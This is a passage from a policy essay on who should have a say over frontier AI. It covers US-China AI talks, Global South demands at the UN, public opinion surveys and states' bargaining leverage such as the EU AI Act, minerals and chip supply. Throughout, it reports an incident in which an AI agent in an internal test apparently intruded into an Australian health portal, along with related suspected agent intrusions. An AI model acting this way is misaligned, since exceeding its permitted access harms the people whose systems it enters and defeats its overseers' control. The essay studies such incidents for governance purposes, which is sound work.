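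If the agreement also delays the rival by four months, the lead stays at six months. So the argument supports bringing China into any agreement and checking that it complies, but it gives no reason to leave out Norway or Kenya.

The kind of say other states would have also matters. The International Law Commission's procedure, with its wait of up to six months, would use up the entire lead in this example, while an email to Canberra after an intrusion would use up none.

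The argument also assumes that the leader will use its lead to be more cautious. Anthropic says it would do so under some conditions. Trump told the General Assembly that on AI his government would "encourage it, not rein it in". Officials in Beijing can make the same argument with the countries reversed. If they do, each government has a reason to take more risk than it would like.

### Governments answer to their own voters

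Americans can vote out a president whose AI policy they dislike, but not a majority at the UN. Many governments in that majority have never won a free election. If such a majority delayed an American medical project, the patients who suffered would have nobody to hold responsible. This is the most persuasive form of Kratsios's argument from duty, and the all-subjected principle supports it, since Americans are the people who have to obey American law.

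But a government whose primary responsibility is to its own citizens also has responsibilities to other people. If it counts only its own citizens' losses, it can accept a run that leaves the world worse off, as the worked example in the previous section showed. Accountability to voters also supports Australia's claim to a warning. Albanese answers to Australians for the security of their health system, but for 84 days he could not answer for the Medicare breach because nobody had told his government about it.

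The argument from democratic accountability also cannot justify leaving decisions about Chinese models to Beijing, because China's leaders do not face competitive elections. Altman drew a different conclusion from the same principle, telling the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments accountable to their people must help shape them.

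### An agreement between two powers

A narrower version of the view leaves the decision to the United States and China jointly. The practical case for it is good. According to Brookings, the Panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover about 90% of that capacity without involving the other 191.

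The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is a partial precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it, and people all over the world benefited, although their governments had little part in drafting it. But France did not join, which is why Australia was still in court over French fallout ten years later.

The White House announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel with China on 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The Chinese government published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are almost identical. The American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

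The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports on a 10 November speech in which Bessent described the American aims. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| | American account | Chinese account |
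|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose announced in September | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Details added in November | Sharing methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement in command; direct alerts about serious incidents | Closer communication and coordination on safety risks; AI always under human control |

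Trump was slow to support joint guardrails with China. Before the September summit he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, he announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that nobody has said what the guardrails would look like or when the two governments would negotiate them.

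Bessent said the same day that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how that will work. The agreement would not cover a company's research agent.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen within the promised time. But on 17 November the talks were still to come, and neither side had said who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government is known to have announced a separate session of the dialogue since then.

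Other states learn very little from this. The September announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other, as the Greek site InfoCom noted. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources "in either country". Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom VOA also interviewed, expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met neither description, so the two governments would probably not have used the channel to discuss it.

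Third countries could still gain indirectly. Triolo points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents to them. The US government would then have the information Australia needed, although Australia would still depend on US goodwill to receive it.

### China's offer to other states

At the UN, China argues against the American position. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council in September that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He also said that technology giants should accept legal regulation and public oversight, dpa-AFX reports. Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that he wanted developing countries to have a stronger voice and the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. On 31 July he had said that China would consult other countries through the UN on major issues in the future of AI governance, according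 to China Daily (2026).

China is also building an institution. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, according to Brookings. It is to be based in Shanghai. Fu described it to the Council as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited more countries to join.

None of these statements gives another state a say over a particular Chinese model. Fu promised consultation about global governance, but not about training runs at leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Chinese officials present the new organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and it has no known power to inspect or delay a member's models. China is known to have promised incident alerts to only one foreign government, that of the United States.

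Fu did say that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology and products. That right would let Kenya turn down a Chinese model, which it could already do. The remark seems aimed at American pressure on countries to avoid Chinese technology. He also warned in a later Council debate against stretching the idea of national security too far, according to the Egyptian site Elbalad, and that warning seems aimed at the same pressure.

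Chinese authorities published version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September. It updates their classification of risks and recommends countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. An appearance by DeepSeek and Moonshot at the Security Council meeting might have let other governments hear from Chinese developers directly, but it is unclear whether either company spoke.

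Chinese developers do release many of their models with open weights, which the leading American companies mostly withhold. Anyone can download, run and test these models, so a ministry with a few good engineers can learn more about them than about a closed American model. But the ministry gets each model only after release, when nobody can withdraw it, and learns nothing about what the developer runs in-house.

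None of the incidents disclosed in 2026 involved a Chinese company. Chinese AI agents may have caused no incidents, or their developers may not have disclosed them, and a foreign government has no good way to tell which. For now, China's practice on its own models is closer to the American position than its speeches suggest. China also gives up little by supporting the UN while the UN's AI bodies cannot bind anyone.

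### Home-state oversight in 2026

No American agency is known to have discovered any of the year's failures. The known discoverers were Hugging Face, Transluce and the AI companies themselves. This is partly excusable, since Trump signed his order on voluntary access only 16 days before the Medicare breach. But the access scheme would probably have missed the breach even if it had been fully operating, because it covers models awaiting release and the agent was taking part in an internal test.

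Trump told the General Assembly that his government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. However, prosecutors mostly act after something has gone wrong, and only once they learn of it.

People abroad escaped serious harm, but US government oversight had little to do with it. Australia heard about the breach from OpenAI. No warning from the US government has been reported, and it may not have known about the breach.

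Defenders of home-state control can fairly answer that foreign governments did no better. Outsiders had to alert Australia and Canada, and Britain was running one of the tests that went wrong. A vote would not have helped Australia either, because its government would probably have approved a test about medical spending if asked in June.

The main repairs, OpenAI's tighter controls and the promises in the White House accord, also came from inside the developer state. Only the American government can turn such promises into law for American companies. This is a good reason to hold the government responsible for them, but it does not show that the government will act for people abroad when nobody there can see what it is doing.

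Australia would have benefited most from an American rule requiring OpenAI to monitor the run and promptly report the intrusion to the country affected. The United States could adopt such a rule without giving any foreign government a vote. The guardrails that Trump and Xi have promised might include one, but by late November neither president had said so.

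## Global South critiques and what these governments ask for

At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", Jahangir and Hendrix report. The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the same meeting that developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

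Dar feared that safety would become an excuse for excluding countries like his, and Wagner feared that Congo would have to live with technology and rules made by others. Critics of governance led by developer states often voice these and other complaints together, but the complaints lead to different demands. Some of these demands would give the government in Kinshasa a claim to a say in how independently AI agents may act, while others would get it a better price for its cobalt.

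### The 118 absent countries

In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General looked at participation in seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. It found that 118 countries took part in none of them and that seven countries, all developed, took part in all seven, according to *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, a page from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. The initiatives were the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, and declarations by the G7, the Global Partnership on AI and the AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul.

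Only seven countries took part in every initiative on the list, partly because the list included a G7 statement, which no country outside the G7 could have joined. The 118 countries that took part in none are harder to explain by the choice of initiatives, since they make up about 61% of the UN's members. They do not include the whole Global South. Kenya, Nigeria and India signed the Bletchley Declaration, and South Africa belongs to the G20.

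Nobody is known to have repeated the count. If attendance is the measure, the count is out of date, because 163 countries sent delegations to the Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Even if every absent country was one of the 118, more than 80 of the 118 attended. But the states in Geneva adopted no principles and signed nothing, so a strict repeat of the 2024 exercise might show much less change.

Bąk, Sarin and Mak argue in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (2026) that AI systems are arriving in many countries in Asia and the Pacific before those countries have regulators able to evaluate or challenge them. They see the UN as the only forum where every country has an equal seat.

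A defender of the smaller forums can answer that they stayed small so that their members could agree, and that none of them governed a training run anyway. Canada's experience supports this point. It took part in all seven initiatives, yet it was warned about the suspected OpenAI agents months late, by a research lab. Admitting the other 118 countries to the same forums would have given them a share in writing voluntary principles, but would not have got them a warning about an agent.

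### Pacing as gatekeeping

A safety rule can protect the companies it is meant to restrain from competition. Suppose every company must pay for an independent audit, at a price of, say, $20 million, before it trains a model above some capability threshold. OpenAI could easily afford the audit, but a startup in Lahore could not. If the threshold stays fixed while AI improves, ordinary models will eventually cross it, and the startup will need the audit just as it begins to catch up.

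The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Pakistan never joined, is a precedent that any Pakistani diplomat knows well. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. The treaty may have prevented wars, but it also made a temporary lead permanent in law.

President Trump has given the critics a remark they can cite. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that when he was asked after Xi Jinping's September visit about working more closely with China on AI, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". However, he was talking about keeping a lead, not about safety, which suggests that access to AI would be restricted even without safety rules.

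Whether pacing amounts to gatekeeping depends on what slows down. Pakistan loses a product it could otherwise have bought if a company may not sell the finished model there, but not if the company only has to monitor a four-day run more closely or keep the agent off the live internet. Dar can consistently oppose the sales ban and support the other restrictions, and his middle position at the Council leaves room for that.

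His warning applies most strongly to a slowdown that covers only public releases. The company could keep using its newest model in-house, including to build the next one, while everyone else waited, and its lead would grow. Since Anthropic itself judges some of the risk to be greater in internal use, safety and gatekeeping concerns are both reasons to include internal runs in any slowdown.

### Distant risks and present harms

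Critics also complain that international meetings focus on catastrophes that may never happen, while people are already losing jobs, benefits or clean water. The Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil society groups, asks for stronger accountability for large technology companies and robust protection for workers in its *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). In the Global Network Initiative's *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, a participant writing from Nepal found little discussion in Geneva of the environment, Indigenous communities, sexual and gender minorities or people with disabilities. The initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* adds that AI's environmental harms often fall on workers and communities far from those who benefit most.

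Critics elsewhere in the Global South have the opposite worry. Bąk and colleagues, writing about Southeast Asia, say that policymakers there are so busy keeping up with foreign technology that the region has "barely moved the needle" on catastrophic and existential risk. When the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of groups mainly concerned with economic justice, explained its priorities in its submission, it started with safe and trustworthy AI and cited rapidly growing evidence of harm.

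Autonomy has also become harder to classify as a "distant" risk, because the Medicare breach had already happened when delegates met in Geneva. Much of the monitoring that catches an agent copying a list of files would also catch it interfering with a power station, so work on the smaller harm helps address the larger one.

The critics are right that this work takes up too much of officials' time. If a ministry has three people working on AI and all three spend the spring of 2027 preparing for talks about loss of control, nobody is checking the software used to decide who gets a disability payment. That is a good reason to ask little of small governments, such as a contact point for warnings, and to leave the technical work to a shared body.

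### Labour, data and minerals

*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, is the best-known academic version of this critique. It argues that colonial patterns of power have outlasted colonial rule, and that the AI industry can reproduce them when it takes cheap labour and data from poorer countries, tests products there and writes the ethical rules elsewhere. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry.

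The labour behind AI is easy to overlook because it happens far from the finished product. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling violent and abusive text to help OpenAI make ChatGPT safer. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which is used in batteries and electronics. Its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked cobalt to AI infrastructure in her speech to the General Assembly.

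Two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a joint statement during the Geneva session. TWN, a research and advocacy network based in Malaysia, quotes their view that AI innovation "has consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance* lists their main concerns as corporate concentration, unequal access to resources and weak participation by Global South countries.

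The obvious objection is that companies pay for the cobalt and the labelling, and a supplier does not normally get a say in what the customer does next. Decolonial writers would answer that conquest and weak bargaining positions helped set the price. They may well be right, but the natural remedies for an unfair price are a better price, safer work, or a share in the ownership. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wants more "beneficiation", which means processing minerals where they are mined. None of these would give the governments of South Africa or the Democratic Republic of the Congo a say in whether an AI agent built in California gets internet access.

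Basing a say on contribution would also exclude countries that contribute little but are still exposed to harm. Barbados supplies no cobalt and labels little data, but it has a claim to a warning because an AI agent could break into a hospital there as easily as into one in Congo.

Part of the decolonial critique concerns autonomy directly. Mohamed, Png and Isaac object to companies testing products on people with weaker legal protection, citing Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tried out its tools in Nigerian and Kenyan elections. An AI company facing strict limits on unsupervised agents at home could similarly run its first trials in a country with few rules and limited liability. Stricter American rules could then move some of the risk to the Global South. Letting states object only to runs in the United States would not help with that, and the host government might have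 invited the trials.

### A seat without influence

The UN promised in its press release for the Geneva session that the Global South would take part "with full standing to shape outcomes", rather than as observers. But no state negotiated the co-chairs' summary, so a government could have full standing and still have no influence on the summary's contents.

A week before the session, Bąk and colleagues had proposed judging the Dialogue "by follow-through, not participation alone". They wanted it to end with a short list of tasks, named people from different regions in charge of each, regular reports, and a formal way for outsiders to submit evidence. Their suggested model was the Universal Periodic Review, in which every UN member answers other states' questions about its human rights record. Under an AI version, Kenya could publicly ask the United States what it does to make companies monitor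 their agents. The United States might not answer, though, since it declined to attend its own human rights review in November 2025.

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, blames companies more than procedure. He told the General Assembly that a handful of technology companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its scientific panel, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

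Groups outside government also have unequal influence. Global South Alliance's *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026) asks the UN to stop treating civil society as just another "non-state stakeholder", because a campaign group lacks the power and access of a technology giant. For example, a Nepali disability group that dislikes the outcome of a meeting in Geneva cannot call the White House, as a large technology company can.

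Egriselda López, the Dialogue's Salvadoran co-chair, gave the best defence of it at a side event in Geneva. According to the Global Network Initiative, she said it adds to national and regional work by collecting lessons, identifying gaps and investing in capacity, so that developing countries are not overwhelmed by overlapping processes. The Dialogue had also met in full session for only two days. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue after July, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), although people who saw no point in the process probably did not send submissions.

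### When more access is no gain

Many of these critics assume that the Global South needs more AI, but Aneja and Gupta argue that more access doesn't always help. A government can be worse off with a system it can't inspect, repair or afford to replace.

Others at and around the UN have made similar points. The moderator of the side event where López spoke said that "access without agency is dependence". In their summary, which the UN Innovation Network reproduces, the co-chairs call for building "capacity, not access alone". Prime Minister John Briceño of Belize said AI could improve public services, but that poor governance could expose critical systems and leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules from elsewhere.

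Access to AI creates new decisions about autonomy. If the tax office in Dhaka buys an AI agent to sort through returns, someone there must decide whether it can freeze a bank account without approval and how long it may run overnight unsupervised. If nobody in the office can judge this, the office will probably accept the supplier's default settings, and a company abroad will in effect have made the decision. Refusing the agent also does harm, as an advocate of cheaper access could point out, because a slow tax office hurts people. This is a reason to buy the agent together with the training to control it.

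### Would a wider say tighten limits or loosen them?

People who want affected states to have a say often expect those states to favour caution. Others expect governments in a hurry to develop to approve risky systems. The written submissions that the UN collected before the Geneva session are the largest body of evidence on what people outside the frontier companies want.

IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says the UN invited submissions from governments, companies, academics, campaign groups and individuals through an online portal until 30 April 2026. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Most other groups put safety first.

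This result is only weak evidence that a wider say for governments would loosen the limits, because of how the UN asked the question. The form listed seven themes and told respondents to choose at most four, as the copy in CCG and GNI (2026), a joint submission from an Indian research centre and the Global Network Initiative, shows. Respondents did not have to rank the themes they chose, so "first" presumably means the theme that more members of a group picked than any other. To use invented numbers, if 55 out of 60 governments had picked capacity-building and 54 had picked safety, capacity-building would have come first even though 90% of governments also picked safety. The UN's press release gives the order but not the margins.

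The themes also overlap. Two actual submissions show how misleading a count of them can be.

- CCIA (2026), from a technology industry association, picked safety and capacity-building but not "transparency, accountability, and human oversight". It then suggested grouping oversight under the heading of AI safety, so its choice does not show that it opposes oversight.
- Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, wrote on behalf of a group that wants citizens to take part in AI governance. He picked oversight and capacity-building but not safety. Yet he asked for human oversight to cover design and decisions before deployment, which is closer to a limit on autonomy than anything in the association's choice of themes.

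A count of choices for "safety" would include the industry association and leave out Davies.

The respondents were also self-selected organisations and individuals who knew about the portal and had time to fill in a long form. The press release doesn't give the number of governments among them. The figures therefore show roughly what interested parties care about, but are a poor guide to how governments would vote.

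Capacity-building may itself lead to tighter limits. Bąk and colleagues include trained regulators, auditors, incident responders and testing tools in it, and a government that asks for these is asking for the means to check a frontier model. President Emmanuel Macron made much the same request on behalf of France, a rich country, when he told the General Assembly that "we must build the capacity to audit these models". Other governments may mostly want data centres and cheap subscriptions, but they would also have picked capacity-building as their theme on the UN's form.

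### What seven governments said in September

The speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026 show more clearly how governments differ. The Straits Times reports that Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate, counted 128 delegations that raised AI, up from five in 2022. The table uses the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix selected from seven of the speeches. Its last column is an inference from those passages and from each government's other known positions.

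| Government and speaker | Main request or claim | Likely effect on limits |
|---|---|---|
| Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley | Rules that every state has had the opportunity to shape | Depends on the rules |
| South Africa, Foreign Minister Ronald Lamola | An African stake in the rules for developing and deploying AI | Probably tighter |
| Türkiye, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan | A UN convention on AI | Tighter, if it contains real duties |
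| DR Congo, Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka | Support for the Dialogue and a fund for capacity-building | Little direct effect |
| Bangladesh, Prime Minister Tarique Rahman | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access | Little direct effect |
| India, External Affairs Minister S. Jaishankar | Each nation's right to develop its own models and deployment strategies | Looser, or left to each country |
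| Nigeria, Vice President Kashim Shettima | Use of AI for health, education and farming, without "paranoia" | Looser |

Barbados made the clearest claim to a say. Mottley argued that AI will affect every state, so every state should help write the rules, which is close to the all-affected principle. But her argument was about who should write the rules, and a process open to every state could produce strict rules or hardly any.

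Nigeria shows that a state left out of the rule-making may not want stricter rules. In the previous year's debate, it said that AI must stand for "Africa included", according to Digital Watch. In 2026 Shettima, reading a statement from President Bola Tinubu, acknowledged that AI could be used to wage war but refused to let fear decide Nigeria's technological future. If Nigeria had a vote, it might well oppose new restrictions.

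Türkiye went furthest towards binding law. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the UN to explore a similar idea, a framework convention on AI safeguards modelled on the UN's approach to climate change. States usually agree on general duties first in such a treaty and negotiate the details later. This makes the treaty easier to join, but it could take years to affect how any company runs its agents.

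Kenya and South Africa have gone beyond speeches and signed the Call for Control. Within one week, South Africa's government asked for limits on frontier AI, a bigger African role in setting the rules, and more of the gains from its own minerals. These requests are compatible, and Lamola evidently thought so too. The signatures are limited evidence about the Global South as a whole, since most of its governments were not on the first list.

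Governments have reason to want strict rules for foreign laboratories and easy rules for themselves. Closer monitoring of a four-day run in California would not noticeably harm Nigeria, but restrictions on using AI in Nigerian clinics could harm it a great deal. In July, the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right circumstances, according to The Straits Times. Much of that gain would have to come from people in Africa using AI.

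So giving these states more say would probably tighten the limits on what companies do in-house and loosen the restrictions on who may use the finished product. But the World Bank said in August that AI could give developing countries a century of development in a decade if they act quickly. A government that believed this, and thought frontier research would bring it about, might press companies to take more risk, as the states in the malaria example would. Nobody knows how many governments think this way.

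### What people tell pollsters

Governments don't always share their citizens' views, so opinion surveys are a useful check. The broadest figure comes from a 2025 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, cited by Davies, in which 70% of people said AI regulation was necessary. By his count, the survey covered 42 countries, and a majority in each held this view.

KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Roughly three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with roughly two in five in rich ones. They interviewed people online, so in countries where many people have no reliable connection, the sample leaves out a large part of the population, quite possibly the part with the least reason to trust AI.

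The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, including India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye, for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). A median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI, and a median of 16% were more excited than concerned. A median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI well, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

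These last figures are awkward for Kratsios because they suggest that most people outside the two main developer states trust neither of them to regulate AI effectively. They are also awkward for supporters of a strong UN role, since trust in one's own government could support national rules as easily as global ones. India's government, which argues for national control, could point out that 89% of Indians in the survey trusted their own country.

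Neither survey is good evidence of what people think about AI agents. The pollsters interviewed people between late 2024 and spring 2025, before the 2026 incidents, and Pew did not survey Barbados, Bangladesh or Congo. Many respondents may also have been thinking of chatbots rather than agents. The participant from Nepal explains that many people in the Global South think of AI mainly as a tool for producing content, and that for them ChatGPT is AI. Wanting rules for a chatbot that gets facts wrong does not show what someone thinks about an agent that works alone for four days.

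### Autonomy itself

Very little of the evidence from the Global South concerns AI autonomy itself. None of the seven themes on the UN's form covered how long an agent should run without approval or who should be told when it goes wrong. "Human oversight" came closest and ranked high among the submissions, but the term is broad enough to include both a caseworker checking a benefits decision and an engineer stopping a training run.

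One submission did make autonomy the central question, but it came from CFG, a think tank in Brussels, and not from the Global South. CFG asked at what level of autonomy each system operates and whether anyone governs that level.

Treating oversight as a human rights issue may have made it harder for some governments to discuss. The statement of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building does not mention human rights, according to EJIL: Talk! Governments that avoid mentioning human rights at the UN might still accept a duty to keep AI agents out of other countries' computers, and would be more likely to say so if it were discussed as a safety issue.

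Demands for human control are much clearer in military matters. Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* reports that Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council in 2025 that applications "without meaningful human control" should be prohibited. On 24 November 2026 a Pakistani ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, told the Council that decisions on nuclear weapons must remain with humans. Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) adds that he also wanted developing countries to take part in developing technologies that matter to everyone. But Pakistan made its demands for human control about weapons, and the Panel and the Dialogue may discuss only non-military AI.

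Civil society groups have asked for firm prohibitions in civilian life too. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue on AI* lists the uses to be prohibited: mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that applies lethal force, and AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The agent that entered the Medicare portal would have broken none of these prohibitions, because it was being used to research health spending, which is harmless.

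A government that wanted to prevent a repeat would instead have to ask for limits on what an agent may access while nobody is watching, whatever its task. The Call for Control, which Kenya and South Africa have signed, comes nearest to this with its proposals on testing and capability thresholds. Most other governments in the Global South argue in their speeches and submissions for a part in making the rules, but don't say how they would decide about a four-day run. The consultations before the Dialogue's session in May 2027 would be a good time to ask them.

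## The view that a say depends on bargaining power

The United States agreed to an AI incident channel with China, but no similar offer to Australia is publicly known, even after the Medicare breach. People who think a state's say depends on its bargaining power would expect this. China builds frontier models and can cut off exports of rare earths, a group of metals that American industry needs, while Australia had not threatened to withhold anything.

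On this view, developer states and their companies listen to governments that can harm their interests, and a speech or a seat at an international forum in New York or Geneva changes little by itself. Because this is a prediction about what states will get and leaves open what they are owed, someone can accept it and still think that OpenAI wronged Australia.

### When a threat works

Suppose a government lets a frontier AI company sell in its country only if the company reports any intrusion by its agents within 48 hours, and complying costs $10 million a year (the dollar figures here are invented). If the company earns $500 million a year in the European Union, it will comply there, but if it earns only $1 million a year in Malawi, it will leave. Thirty countries worth $1 million each could make it comply by acting together, which is the main reason for small states to form a coalition.

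The government must also be willing to carry out the threat. If its hospitals already depend on the company's model, a ban may hurt the hospitals more than the company, and the company will know this. Each of the thirty countries has a reason to keep buying from the company quietly while the other 29 refuse to.

A successful threat by one state may or may not help the others. If the EU makes a company monitor its long runs more closely, people in Malawi are safer too, because the company can't monitor a run for Europeans only. But the company can easily report intrusions to the EU without reporting them to Malawi.

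### Market access and the EU AI Act

The EU has the clearest leverage of this kind. Its AI Act covers any general-purpose model that a company places on the EU market, wherever the company trained it. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 basic calculations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also test and secure the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model before its training ends.

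These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or take it off the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In 2025, before the Commission could fine anyone, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign. Under the code, a developer reports a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it, whereas OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The signing of the code is probably the best evidence for the bargaining view, because American companies accepted duties from a foreign authority with a large market.

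The Act would still have done little for Australia. The companies report to the Commission and to European authorities, not to the Australian government. The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and the June agent was running in an internal test, so lawyers could argue over whether the Act covered it. A breach that exposed only file names and statistics also might not count as serious.

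No fine or withdrawal under the new powers has become public so far, though four months is a short time for such a case. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks governments are neglecting the laws they already have. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports him arguing that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the US government to enforce European law and existing laws against hacking, and to make developers liable. In his view, the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' reckless behaviour.

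He may underestimate the cost to Europe. President Trump threatened in August 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. A large fine on OpenAI could therefore lead to tariffs that cost European carmakers more than the fine cost OpenAI, and the Commission has to consider that before it acts.

### Purchasing and the courts

A ministry that buys AI can write conditions into the contract without a treaty. It could require the supplier to report any intrusion into the country's public systems by any of the supplier's agents, including agents in training that the ministry never bought. Few governments are likely to have such a clause, but a small government could copy one from a larger government's contract.

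Some governments buy AI mainly to build up a local supplier. At a summit in November 2025, France and Germany announced that their administrations would use a joint product from Mistral and the German software company SAP, which also kept working with OpenAI in Germany. Mistral's chief executive expected several hundred million euros in revenue, according to the newsletter French Tech Journal. Both governments also wanted a legal preference for European digital services. These measures may make both countries less dependent on American companies, but they do not give those companies a reason to change how they run their agents.

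Liability and criminal law depend on the people and assets a court can reach. A company with staff, customers and bank accounts in a country has to take its courts seriously. Australia could summon an OpenAI executive to Sydney and is now drafting penalties, but a court in Malawi might have no company assets to seize.

### Minerals, energy and data-centre sites

The Democratic Republic of the Congo suspended its cobalt exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas. The price rose sharply, so a poor country can move a world market. But most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and electronics, and Chinese companies refine most of it. If Congo withheld cobalt to make OpenAI monitor its agents, carmakers and Chinese refiners would suffer long before OpenAI did. Congo would also lose export income it badly needs.

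China's rare earths give it more bargaining power because it does most of the refining as well as the mining. China restricted exports in 2025, and the United States eased some of its own trade restrictions in the deals that followed.

The non-developer states with the most leverage over AI are rich ones that host key parts of the chip supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory used with them. These governments could in theory halt the growth of frontier AI within a few years. The Netherlands has restricted ASML's exports to China, largely at the request of the United States, so it has used this power for one developer state against another. It would struggle to use that power against the United States, which protects it militarily and controls some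 of the parts in ASML's machines.

Countries that host data centres have a different kind of power, which grows after construction. Before a data centre is built, the company can choose among many sites, so the host competes to please it. Afterwards the company cannot move the building, and the host can cut the electricity or change the rules. But the company can much more easily move a four-day run to another data centre.

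So far, governments have mostly bargained over other things. Canada's voluntary agreement with leading AI companies on new data centres covers noise, pollution, water and electricity, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November 2026 to explore cooperation on computing infrastructure and on testing advanced AI, drawing on their strengths in fields including clean energy. Their statement, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, does not make hosting conditional on safety. The closest to such a bargain is the Australian committee's proposal for early access to models in return for the right to train them in Australia, but the government would have to adopt it and a company would have to want to train there.

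### When the supplier holds the leverage

States that buy AI chips and models also depend on the countries that supply them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, and controlled exports of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. Eighteen allies and partners were exempt from most of the limits, but Singapore, Poland, India and Kenya were not. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, but these governments had seen how quickly Washington could restrict their access to chips and model weights.

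The worry has continued since the rule ended. WGAU's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026) reports that at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, Emmanuel Macron urged the United States to share its most advanced AI. He did so even though France has Mistral and a permanent seat on the Security Council.

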